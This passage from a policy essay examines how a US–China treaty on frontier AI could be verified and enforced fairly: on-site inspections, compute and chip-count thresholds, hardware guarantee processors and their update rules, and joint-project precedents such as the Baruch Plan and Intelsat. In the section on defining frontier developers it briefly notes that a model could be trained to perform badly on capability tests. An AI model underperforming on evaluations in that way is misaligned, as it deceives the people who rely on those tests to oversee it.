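Security features inside the chips reveal the most, but they are the hardest to apply equally. China would have to trust features designed by American companies, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate a cost of $120 billion for 4 million chips.

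Taps and sensors are a better basis for equal treatment, because inspectors can attach similar devices to both countries' chips. Baker and colleagues recommend using one simple, open design that all parties examine, and taking apart a random sample of devices to look for hidden functions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the harder case where the two sides can't agree on a processor they both trust.

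The sensors would need testing on both countries' hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses electrical recordings from Nvidia's H200 chips, including some where training was hidden inside declared services for customers. If engineers calibrated the method only on Nvidia chips, it might detect cheating in a Virginia data centre but miss it in one that uses Huawei chips.

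The layers that rely on people are the most ready, but staff in different countries face different risks. A Chinese engineer who talks to foreign inspectors may fear the security services, and an American on a classified project could go to prison. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between inspectors and staff, which would make it harder to identify or silence a whistleblower. The treaty should let inspectors choose whom they meet and exclude managers and officials from the room. Large teams also make secrets harder to keep. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the research.

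### Private, state and military developers

Private developers already admit some outside evaluators, but on their own terms. The nonprofit METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further, with a plan to embed evaluators who have access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A treaty could let developers remove secrets from public inspection reports, but it should not let them edit the confidential versions that the treaty body uses to decide whether a state has complied.

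The Chinese government could immediately order a company to admit inspectors, but it could also order the staff to mislead them. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that Chinese regulators can lack the independence to enforce even national law. It also notes that IAEA inspectors already work in China alongside the national nuclear authorities. The same arrangement would suit both leading AI powers. A Chinese regulator or an American auditor could accompany the international inspectors but not replace them, and each state would answer for any obstruction by its companies.

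Military sites are the most obvious way around a treaty, since either government could move a prohibited training run to a defence ministry's data centre. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes compute rules for military AI only, because rules for general-purpose models are more contentious. But companies could then train a model without limits and sell it to the armed forces, so a treaty should cover all large data centres, whoever runs them.

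The treaty could exempt small devices from inspection, since they can't train a frontier model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI in weapons. At a classified data centre, sealed sensors could report only the site's total compute and whether any run exceeded the limit. A government that refused even this would have to keep the site too small for frontier training.

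Leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, more often than leading American developers do. Nobody can monitor every downloaded copy, so rules on how companies run their models would burden American developers more. A ban on publishing weights would burden Chinese developers more. Inspecting training and requiring the same tests before any release, public or private, treats both countries alike. Inspectors can test a published model without the developer's help, but they still need access to learn how it was trained.

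Developers could also escape inspection by training abroad. The treaty should count all the chips a developer controls, including those it rents in other countries, and require both the developer and the data centre's owner to declare them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where chips are by timing their replies to trusted servers. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. This method was proposed for checking American exports, so a treaty would have to extend it to chips inside the United States. Otherwise it would monitor only foreign buyers.

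The choice of inspectors also affects equality. Baker and colleagues note that developers may trust a third party more than a rival government, but an international body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, each leading power's verification office could employ citizens of other countries.

### Deciding who counts as a frontier developer

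A list of names is the simplest way to define "frontier developer", but also the worst, because it would miss new companies and governments would be unlikely to include their own secret programmes.

Model capability is closer to what the parties fear, but inspectors can measure it only once a model exists, and a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss also depends on the text used, so a test written mostly in English could make a Chinese model look weaker than it is.

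Compute thresholds are easier to measure, but proposals disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared four proposals to ban training above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶, so the highest limit would not have blocked their training.

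The number of chips an organization controls is the best starting point for deciding whom to inspect, because inspectors can count chips before training begins and can apply the count to ministries as well as companies. The count would also include weather forecasters and cloud providers that train no frontier models, but they could receive lighter inspections once they had shown what they used their chips for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, apply a similar principle to compute reports, preferring to count some harmless work as AI development than to miss work that matters.

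### How a threshold can miss its author

Even a chip count can be unfair if the drafter chooses the unit. Suppose state A writes a treaty that will also bind state B, and each has one frontier developer. Developer A has 40,000 advanced chips at two sites, and developer B has 100,000 older chips at one site. Developer A's chips are each 2.5 times as fast, so the two developers have equal capacity. Both use 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations on their latest model, but developer A uses a much larger share of them for reinforcement learning.

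| Who is inspected | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Any site with more than 50,000 AI chips | Missed, with 20,000 at each site | Inspected, with 100,000 |
| Any model with more than 10²⁶ operations of pretraining | Missed, with 8 × 10²⁵ | Inspected, with 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Anyone controlling capacity equal to 50,000 of B's chips | Inspected, with 100,000 | Inspected, with 100,000 |
| Any model with more than 10²⁶ operations in all stages of training | Inspected, with 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Inspected, with 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

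Under the first two rules, only the rival's developers would be inspected, even though neither rule names a country. Before signing, each party should apply every definition to the actual developers in both leading states, and then to a developer that splits its chips between sites or moves work from one stage of training to another.

### Protecting secrets

The strongest objection from companies and armed forces is that inspectors would learn how to copy the best models or where to attack. Baker and colleagues propose a small computing cluster that both sides secure. The inspectors supply and guard the chips inside, while the developer controls the outer room and searches everyone who leaves. The developer's model goes in, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out.

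Cryptography could reduce the need for trust further. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that a developer can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Lawfare makes much the same argument for a treaty between the United States and China. These methods answer a large part of the objection, but proof that a declared training run followed the rules does not rule out a second, undeclared run. Inspectors would still need to count chips and measure their activity. Rivals would also learn where data centres are, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same disclosure about their nuclear bases.

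NIPP, an American defence think tank, objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and unsuited to arms control, which relies on counting and capping. This is partly right, because counting chips cannot show whether a model is dangerous, so inspectors need to test models too. NIPP also argues that slowing everyone else down would help China catch up. That is a good argument against limits that China could evade, but also a reason to want inspectors in Chinese data centres.

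### What outsiders can see

If a state refuses access, other countries can still find its largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because a site with 1,000 chips has cooling much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

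A state that deliberately hides a site has a better chance of escaping detection. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and 100,000 would perform 10²⁶ in about a month.

Sales records help to narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It could trace another 1.1 million to China but not to a specific company. Outside monitoring probably reveals more about the United States, where companies publish accounts and local governments release building permits. A treaty that relied on such monitoring would therefore benefit China more.

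Satellites and sales records also can't show whether a known site is training a prohibited model or serving customers.

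## Building the rules into AI chips

Inspectors could more easily learn what a data centre is computing if its chips kept secure records, and they would have less to check if the chips could not run prohibited jobs. Researchers have proposed hardware that would do both, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A government that wanted to exceed a compute threshold would then have to bypass the controls on the chips in its own data centres, which is probably harder than winning a vote or turning away an inspector. But a state that designed the hardware or controlled its rules could still exempt itself.

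### Chips that prove and chips that block

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes two additions to an ordinary AI chip. The first is a guarantee processor, ideally built to a public design, which handles all data and instructions going to or from the AI chip. The second is a tamper-proof enclosure around both chips. The guarantee processor can sign the data it sends, so a recipient can confirm that the data came from that device and that nobody has altered it. A large training run uses thousands of chips, so their guarantee processors would have to exchange signed counts of operations to work out the total.

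The same hardware could support two different kinds of treaty. In one, the chips only produce evidence of what they ran. A developer can run anything it likes and can show an inspector a signed record that a run used, say, 8 × 10²⁵ operations, without handing over the model. The developer always knows what the record would prove and can decline to share it. The other parties would treat a refusal as a warning and respond by other means, perhaps by dropping their own limits.

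In the other treaty, the chips block forbidden work. Each guarantee processor contains a set of rules and stops any job that breaks them, such as a training run above the compute threshold for a model that has not passed certain safety checks. The rules would operate even if the strongest party objected, because no vote, inspection or penalty has to come first. They would also prevent a sudden exit, because no state could rewrite them by itself. If the chips only proved compliance, a state could quickly leave the treaty with all its computing capacity intact.

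Blocking is also difficult because a processor can count operations but cannot detect whether a person asking a biology question is making a vaccine or a weapon. The harm depends on what that person does with the answer. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that the chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training and that developers supply signed test results for other powerful models.

### Who controls the updates

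The rules inside the chips would need regular changes, because training methods improve and engineers find bugs. Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme works as follows:

1. A small set of approving states, or approvers, each hold a secret signing key. The guarantee processors, which receive the matching public keys when the factory assembles them, accept a rule change only if every approver has signed it.
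2. Each update expires after a period written into it, for example three months. If the owner has installed nothing newer by then, the chip locks.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current one.

If the rule built into the chips had no expiry date, a state could sign a stricter rule and leave its own chips running the old one. But each step also gives someone a way to cheat or to obstruct the others.

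At the first step, one state can block any change. This veto is stronger than one in a council, where the other parties could still agree to observe a lower threshold among themselves if China blocked it. If the guarantee processors required China's signature, China could keep the lower threshold off the chips even in the data centres of countries that wanted it.

The third step creates two opposite dangers. If an extension needs too many signatures, a few states can withhold theirs and let every chip in the world lock unless the others meet their demands. If it needs too few, a state can publicly agree to a stricter update, secretly sign an extension of the old rules, and keep using them in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed. With n approvers and e signatures required, any e of them can secretly extend the old rules, and any n − e + 1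 can block an extension.

| Approvers | Signatures needed to extend | States needed to extend secretly | States needed to lock every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If the United States and China were the only approvers, either could always do one of these things alone. Adding a third approver solves that problem, though any two could then threaten the remaining one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of smaller states could act as a single approver, and such a group could be the third. Having five approvers, with three signatures needed for an extension, would be safer still.

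Technical measures can make a secret extension harder. Chips could report which version they are running, and their hardware could block a return to an earlier one. The approvers' signing keys could be stored in guarantee processors that number every signature, so that no state could sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that idea to further research.

### Alternatives to approval by everyone

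| Rule for changes | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All approvers sign | Other states imposing a rule on one of them | One state can block any change, including a repair |
| Any k of n states sign | A veto held by one state, if k is low enough | The others can combine against one state |
| Ratchet, under which rules can only loosen | Unexpected new restrictions | The parties cannot lower a threshold or force a repair |
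| Fallback to basic rules when an update expires | A shutdown of all AI computing | Hard to build, and frontier training still stops |

A k-of-n rule works like an ordinary vote, so the earlier calculations about vetoes apply. Its particular danger in chips is that the winning side can carry out the decision without the loser's help. An update aimed at chips used mainly in China would take effect in Chinese data centres as soon as the old version expired.

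A ratchet avoids this because owners install an update only if it gives them more freedom. It might suit a treaty that governments signed in a hurry after an AI disaster. The first rules could forbid every job above a moderate size, and later updates could exempt kinds of work that had proved safe. In calmer conditions, a ratchet would work in the wrong direction because it would let the parties raise a compute threshold but never lower it.

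With fallback rules, an expired chip could still run any job in a small cluster with slow connections, and perhaps also models that the authorities had already approved. Hospitals and banks could keep using AI while governments argued, so threats to withhold an extension would be less effective. States might also accept a k-of-n rule more readily if the worst outcome were a return to the fallback rules. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept an indefinite loss of frontier research, and they expect early versions of the hardware to lack fallback rules.

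The approvers could also write limits on future rules into the chips. A general promise that no rule will favour one country is too vague for a processor to check, but a narrower limit modelled on the Montreal Protocol's adjustments might work. The chips could accept a new number within a fixed range for an existing threshold if a k-of-n majority signs it, and require every approver's signature for a new kind of rule.

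### When one state finds a flaw and blocks the repair

One approver could discover a way around the guarantee processors and use it on its own chips while every other state remains bound. If the others learn of the flaw and write a repair, the first state can withhold its signature, perhaps claiming that the repair is a disguised restriction. If the others let the current version expire instead, they lock their own chips while the first state keeps using its own.

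Aarne and Petrie consider this possibility serious enough to make blocking chips unacceptable to many important states. The harm is smaller if the chips only prove things, because the other parties can respond at once with unrestricted chips of their own. This is one reason Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on proof to be more stable.

A treaty that used blocking chips would need a separate procedure for repairs. The chips could accept a repair signed by all approvers but one, which would expire after 30 days unless the last approver signed it or the others renewed it. This would require at least three approvers, and preferably five or more, because with two, either could rewrite the rules alone. Even with five, four states could disguise a hostile rule against the fifth as a repair. That seems a smaller danger than a flaw that can't be repaired, provided that the repair's code is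 public and the fifth state's engineers can show what it does.

### Why equal installation can mean unequal limits

A treaty that requires guarantee processors in every new AI chip could still favour one side, because the chips already in use would not have them. Suppose all chips are equally fast, state A owns 4 million older chips and state B owns 500,000, and each then buys 2 million new chips with guarantee processors. If a rule stops the new chips from training a model, A can still use 67% of its capacity to train it and B only 20%, even though both have complied fully with the treaty.

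The treaty should therefore equalise the leading powers' stocks of chips without processors, as well as requiring processors in new chips. Aarne and Petrie propose using manufacturers' and governments' records to take a census of older chips, after which owners could send some back for retrofitting. The census could probably find nearly all the older chips, though not any in a secret government data centre. Each leading power could then retire its remaining older chips, retrofit them or place them under inspection until both powers had the same small number left. Blocking rules should start only then. Starting earlier would exempt the state with more older chips for a few years, which may be a long time in AI.

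A government might also report that 20,000 chips were lost in transit when it had moved them to a hidden site, where a secretly extended update could let them run under old rules. One remedy is to give each chip an operating licence, a signed permission that must be renewed regularly. Missing chips stop working, wherever they are, if nobody renews their licences.

Whoever issues the licences could also switch off a rival's data centres. To prevent that, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would switch off only if all of them refused. This protects honest owners, but a state that hid chips could license them itself, so withholding licences would no longer disable missing chips. A better rule would require two signatures, at least one from outside the state where the chip is registered. With five or more issuing states, an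 honest owner could probably still find a foreign state willing to sign.

### Trusting hardware that a rival designed

Governments have reason to distrust each other's security hardware. Outsiders long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards. The suspicions about the design of one, the DES cipher, proved largely unfounded, but the American standards agency withdrew the other, a random number generator, in 2014. Experts needed years to determine which suspicions were justified. A physical enclosure would be harder to judge than an encryption method because the science of hardware security is less settled.

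Aarne and Petrie doubt that the security features in today's commercial chips would be good enough for a treaty. Manufacturers designed them for lower stakes, release new products in a hurry, and often tie the features closely to their own proprietary systems. Aarne and Petrie discuss several other approaches:

- *Joint design.* Engineers from rival countries develop the parts together and justify each choice to one another. A hidden weakness is then harder to introduce, because its author has to give a good reason for it.
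- *Duplicate parts.* Each bloc makes its own guarantee processor, both process the same data, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one does not help its maker unless the other has it too. The two sides still need an enclosure they both trust, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% of the chip's price to 10%.
- *Exchanged enclosures.* Each bloc makes the enclosures for the other's chips, so each wants them to be as strong as possible. This would not work for the guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

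Joint design of the enclosure and duplicate guarantee processors would probably suit the United States and China best. Other countries could also trust the result if they believed the two were not colluding.

A sound design is of little use if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie would place cameras and a representative of each major bloc in every factory, have a different organisation test the processors, and assign finished devices to customers at random. Inspectors would also take apart a small sample. If they examine a fraction p of the devices and n of them are compromised, the chance of examining at least one compromised device is approximately

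1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Examining one device in every thousand gives a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them, and more than 99.9% if there are 10,000, but only about 10% if there are 100. Sampling therefore works well against a state that needs thousands of chips to train a forbidden model. It offers little protection against model theft, which Aarne and Petrie warn may take only one compromised device.

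### What exists in late 2026

No manufacturer appears to sell an AI chip with a guarantee processor of this kind. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers retrofits and changes to firmware, the software built into a device, as well as new hardware. The mechanisms that companies have tested and deployed are much simpler. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated the use of reply times to check the location of Nvidia's H100 chips.

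Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, offers its customers a free tool called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the tool at neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes (2026), *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). It monitors more than 100,000 chips, equal to about half a percent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cited an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive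 told the Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act but has not yet passed it. The original version would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act* (2025)). A House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a Democratic co-sponsor, Bill Foster, has said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could be met (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee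 members want in the year-end defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defence bill in June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. These could be location checks, signed statements from trusted companies, or periodic audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objected that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. The bill says only that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch, which is weaker than the prohibition that supporters claim it contains, as in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*.

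None of these mechanisms has to cover chips used inside the United States. Huizenga's bill does not direct the department to apply any requirement to chips there, and it allows the department to set different requirements for different regions and buyers. Nvidia's new condition applies only to companies abroad, and American data centres may choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence. These limits are normal for an export control, which is meant to keep chips away from certain foreigners, but a treaty that adopted them unchanged would exempt chips used in the United States. The closest the legislation comes to a guarantee processor is a study in the Senate bill. Officials would assess tamper prevention and workload verification (checks on what a chip is computing), which could lead to further requirements for exported chips, according to a summary titled *Chip Security Act*.

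China has already objected to possible American controls in the chips it imports. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)).

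China published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and it had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Huawei. But its concern about future chips was reasonable, since the American proposals would give one government information about other countries' data centres and offer nothing in return. A treaty could address this concern by requiring the leading powers, including the United States and China, to install the same jointly designed hardware in their own data centres before other countries do.

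### If a chipmaking state leaves or never joins

If the United States joined a treaty enforced by blocking chips and later withdrew, the guarantee processors in its data centres would keep enforcing the last update until it expired. The remaining approvers could then refuse an extension, and the American government could not lift the restrictions with its signature alone. It could return older chips to service, order new ones without guarantee processors, or try to break into the chips it already had, but those steps would take time, giving the other parties a chance to notice and react. With chips that only produce proofs, the United States could stop supplying the proofs without losing any computing capacity.

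Chips in other countries would continue to work under the treaty, including those designed by American companies. The remaining parties could still exchange signed records and enforce the rules on themselves if they had the full design and did not depend on a server or key in the United States. They would find it harder to fix flaws and replace broken chips without the original manufacturer.

The departed state's signature would be a bigger problem, because if every rule change still required it, that state could prevent the remaining parties from ever changing their own rules. The factory settings should therefore allow all the other approvers, acting together, to remove the key of a state that leaves. They could misuse this power to push out a state that wanted to stay, because the chip would process a withdrawal and an expulsion in the same way. This risk is hard to avoid, but it shrinks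 as more approvers have to agree, and it is greatest with only two approvers, when either could remove the other.

If the United States never took part, its data centres would contain no guarantee processors enforcing the treaty. The parties could demand the hardware in chips they bought, or try to retrofit it, but this would limit only their own developers. It could not stop an American company from training a larger model in Texas, or record that it had done so. The parties would have good reason to choose chips that prove compliance over chips that block violations, so that they could lift their own limits quickly if an outsider pulled ahead.

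## Putting frontier development into a joint international project

Inspections and chip controls both leave each leading AI power with its own developers. A treaty could instead require its members to build frontier AI only through a project they jointly own. No member would then have a national programme to exempt from the rules. But a state that controlled the project's votes or data centres could use the shared AI as if it were its own, so drafters would have to settle who owns the project and who can overrule whom.

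### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed an arrangement like this for nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the proposal on June 14 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had 12 member states. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could research atomic explosives. This would have simplified inspection, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else would have been illegal whatever its owner claimed to be making.

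Baruch also wanted punishments that no great power could block in the Security Council, and insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted to punish any country that seized one of the authority's plants, because he thought it might then have a bomb within 12 months.

The two superpowers disagreed about who should give up what first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working, but the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to a survey of its nuclear resources at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have walked away after the survey, having learned a great deal and given up little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had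 only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that his own government was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament before inspection. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, national laws would punish violators, and the Security Council veto would still apply. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

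On December 30, 1946, ten members of the Commission approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946). Gromyko objected that the report placed the control system outside the Security Council, that its treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on the weapons should have come first. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the plan was never adopted.

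Wallace and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. They were probably right about a superpower caught building bombs, but a rule without a veto would still have been useful for smaller breaches, where governments want a lawful penalty short of war.

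A better voting rule would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Many American officials also wanted to keep their monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

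An AI project would face the same dispute over timing. China would not want to close its national programme, or reveal where its chips were, while American developers kept training models. A treaty could require both countries to transfer their chips in matching instalments, perhaps a tenth of each country's stock at a time, with each instalment due only after inspectors had confirmed the previous one.

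### How American control of Intelsat declined

Intelsat, an organisation that owned and ran a global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging precedent. The United States could have built the network alone, but it chose a joint project in the early 1960s because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements with the United States in 1964. Five years later the satellites covered every inhabited continent.

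Each member's votes were based on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members, so the United States could not take them without some European support. For several of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then overrule Europe on these decisions. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

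The interim agreements required the members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. Management of the system then passed in stages from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself. The members also limited any one governor to 40% of the votes on Intelsat's board and divided any excess equally among the other governors.

By itself, that limit would have left the United States with a veto, since important decisions needed two thirds of the votes. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) removed the veto by also letting a measure pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of how many votes they held. On a board of 20, the United States needed three other governors to join it in blocking a measure. An AI treaty with weighted votes could copy this clause to remove the largest member's veto without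 reducing its voting weight.

The United States accepted this decline because it expected its technological lead to shrink anyway and cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. It also had less to lose than it would in AI, because armed forces built their own satellite systems and Intelsat did not replace national programmes in the area where governments trusted each other least. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a much smaller rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

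### Proposals for a single AI developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the economically valuable work people do. A single, highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, would be the only lawful developer of advanced AI. Member states would forbid all other training above 10²⁴ operations and deny AI chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. All members would share the benefits, but only carefully selected researchers would work on the most advanced systems.

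A limit that low would leave very little room for national programmes, since it is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. But Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility and gave no voting rule. Without one, nobody can tell whether MAGIC would bind its strongest member or be controlled by it.

More recent proposals differ over whether the project should come before or after a general agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a partnership of companies and allied governments led by the United States. If the partnership had a clear lead over its adversaries, it might face less pressure to release systems quickly than a purely national project would. That benefit depends on China being outside the partnership and behind it technologically. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers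 a global project as one possible condition for relaxing limits that states have already accepted. This order seems safer, because inspectors would have tested their methods before governments pooled their most dangerous technology.

### MacAskill's nine founders

MacAskill's proposal gives the most detail about who would decide. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he names nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of chips. China is not a founder because MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse, but it could join later. He also leaves out Taiwan as a founder to make China more likely to join.

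The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members could not train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without its approval. Non-members that respected the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". They would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with members.

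The training limit is too high to achieve the project's main purpose. It would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so each founder could keep a national frontier programme. The project could change the limit, so it matters who would control that decision.

### Working out the votes

Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies and individuals among them would get no votes.

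The United States could pass or block any ordinary decision alone, so the Banzhaf index would give it all of the voting power on these decisions. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need five other founders, and any four founders could block it. Its four Five Eyes partners would supply four of the five, leaving one more country to persuade. No major decision could pass without the United States, because the other members together would hold only 48% of the votes.

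The nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough for a two-thirds majority. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, the total without any one of them would fall to about 65%, and the remaining founders would need votes from other countries.

These figures assume that somebody votes with all of the equity. If u percentage points carry no vote, and the majority is calculated from the votes that remain, the American share is

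52 / (100 − u),

which reaches two thirds when u is 22.

| Equity that carries no vote | Votes that count | American share | Further votes the United States needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Half of the investors' 23% | 88.5 | 59% | 7 |
| All of the investors' 23% | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The investors' 23% and the 10% for countries in good standing | 67 | 78% | None |

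If companies bought all of the investors' share, or if it went unsold, the United States would have a two-thirds majority by itself. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six founders agree, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out, probably by mistake. Its voting clause requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including treaty amendments, so the United States could rewrite the treaty alone. Drafters should restore the founders' condition and calculate majorities from all equity, voting or not.

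The list of major decisions also leaves out changing the training limit and approving a training run outside the project. It covers only choosing the developer, deploying a model and releasing its weights. If the omitted decisions are ordinary ones, which need only a simple majority, the United States could approve a very large run by an American company or its own defence department and refuse the same request from everyone else. That would restore the national exemption the project was meant to abolish.

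The list includes enforcing the agreement, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself unless the treaty bars an accused member from voting.

### Kill switches and divided weights

Votes matter little if the country hosting the data centres can take them over. MacAskill worries that the United States might seize them once the project has created AGI, so he would put half of the project's computing capacity there and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of all nine access to kill switches.

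A kill switch is only useful if it still works after the host country has seized the data centre. If the data centre stops only when it receives a shutdown signal, the host can block the signal by cutting the cable. It would be safer for the chips to run only while they keep receiving signed permissions, like the operating licences described earlier. If six of the nine founders had to sign, the United States alone could not keep the data centre running, and no single founder could shut it down to win a concession. The host might eventually find a way to bypass the hardware restriction, but the other founders would have some time to respond.

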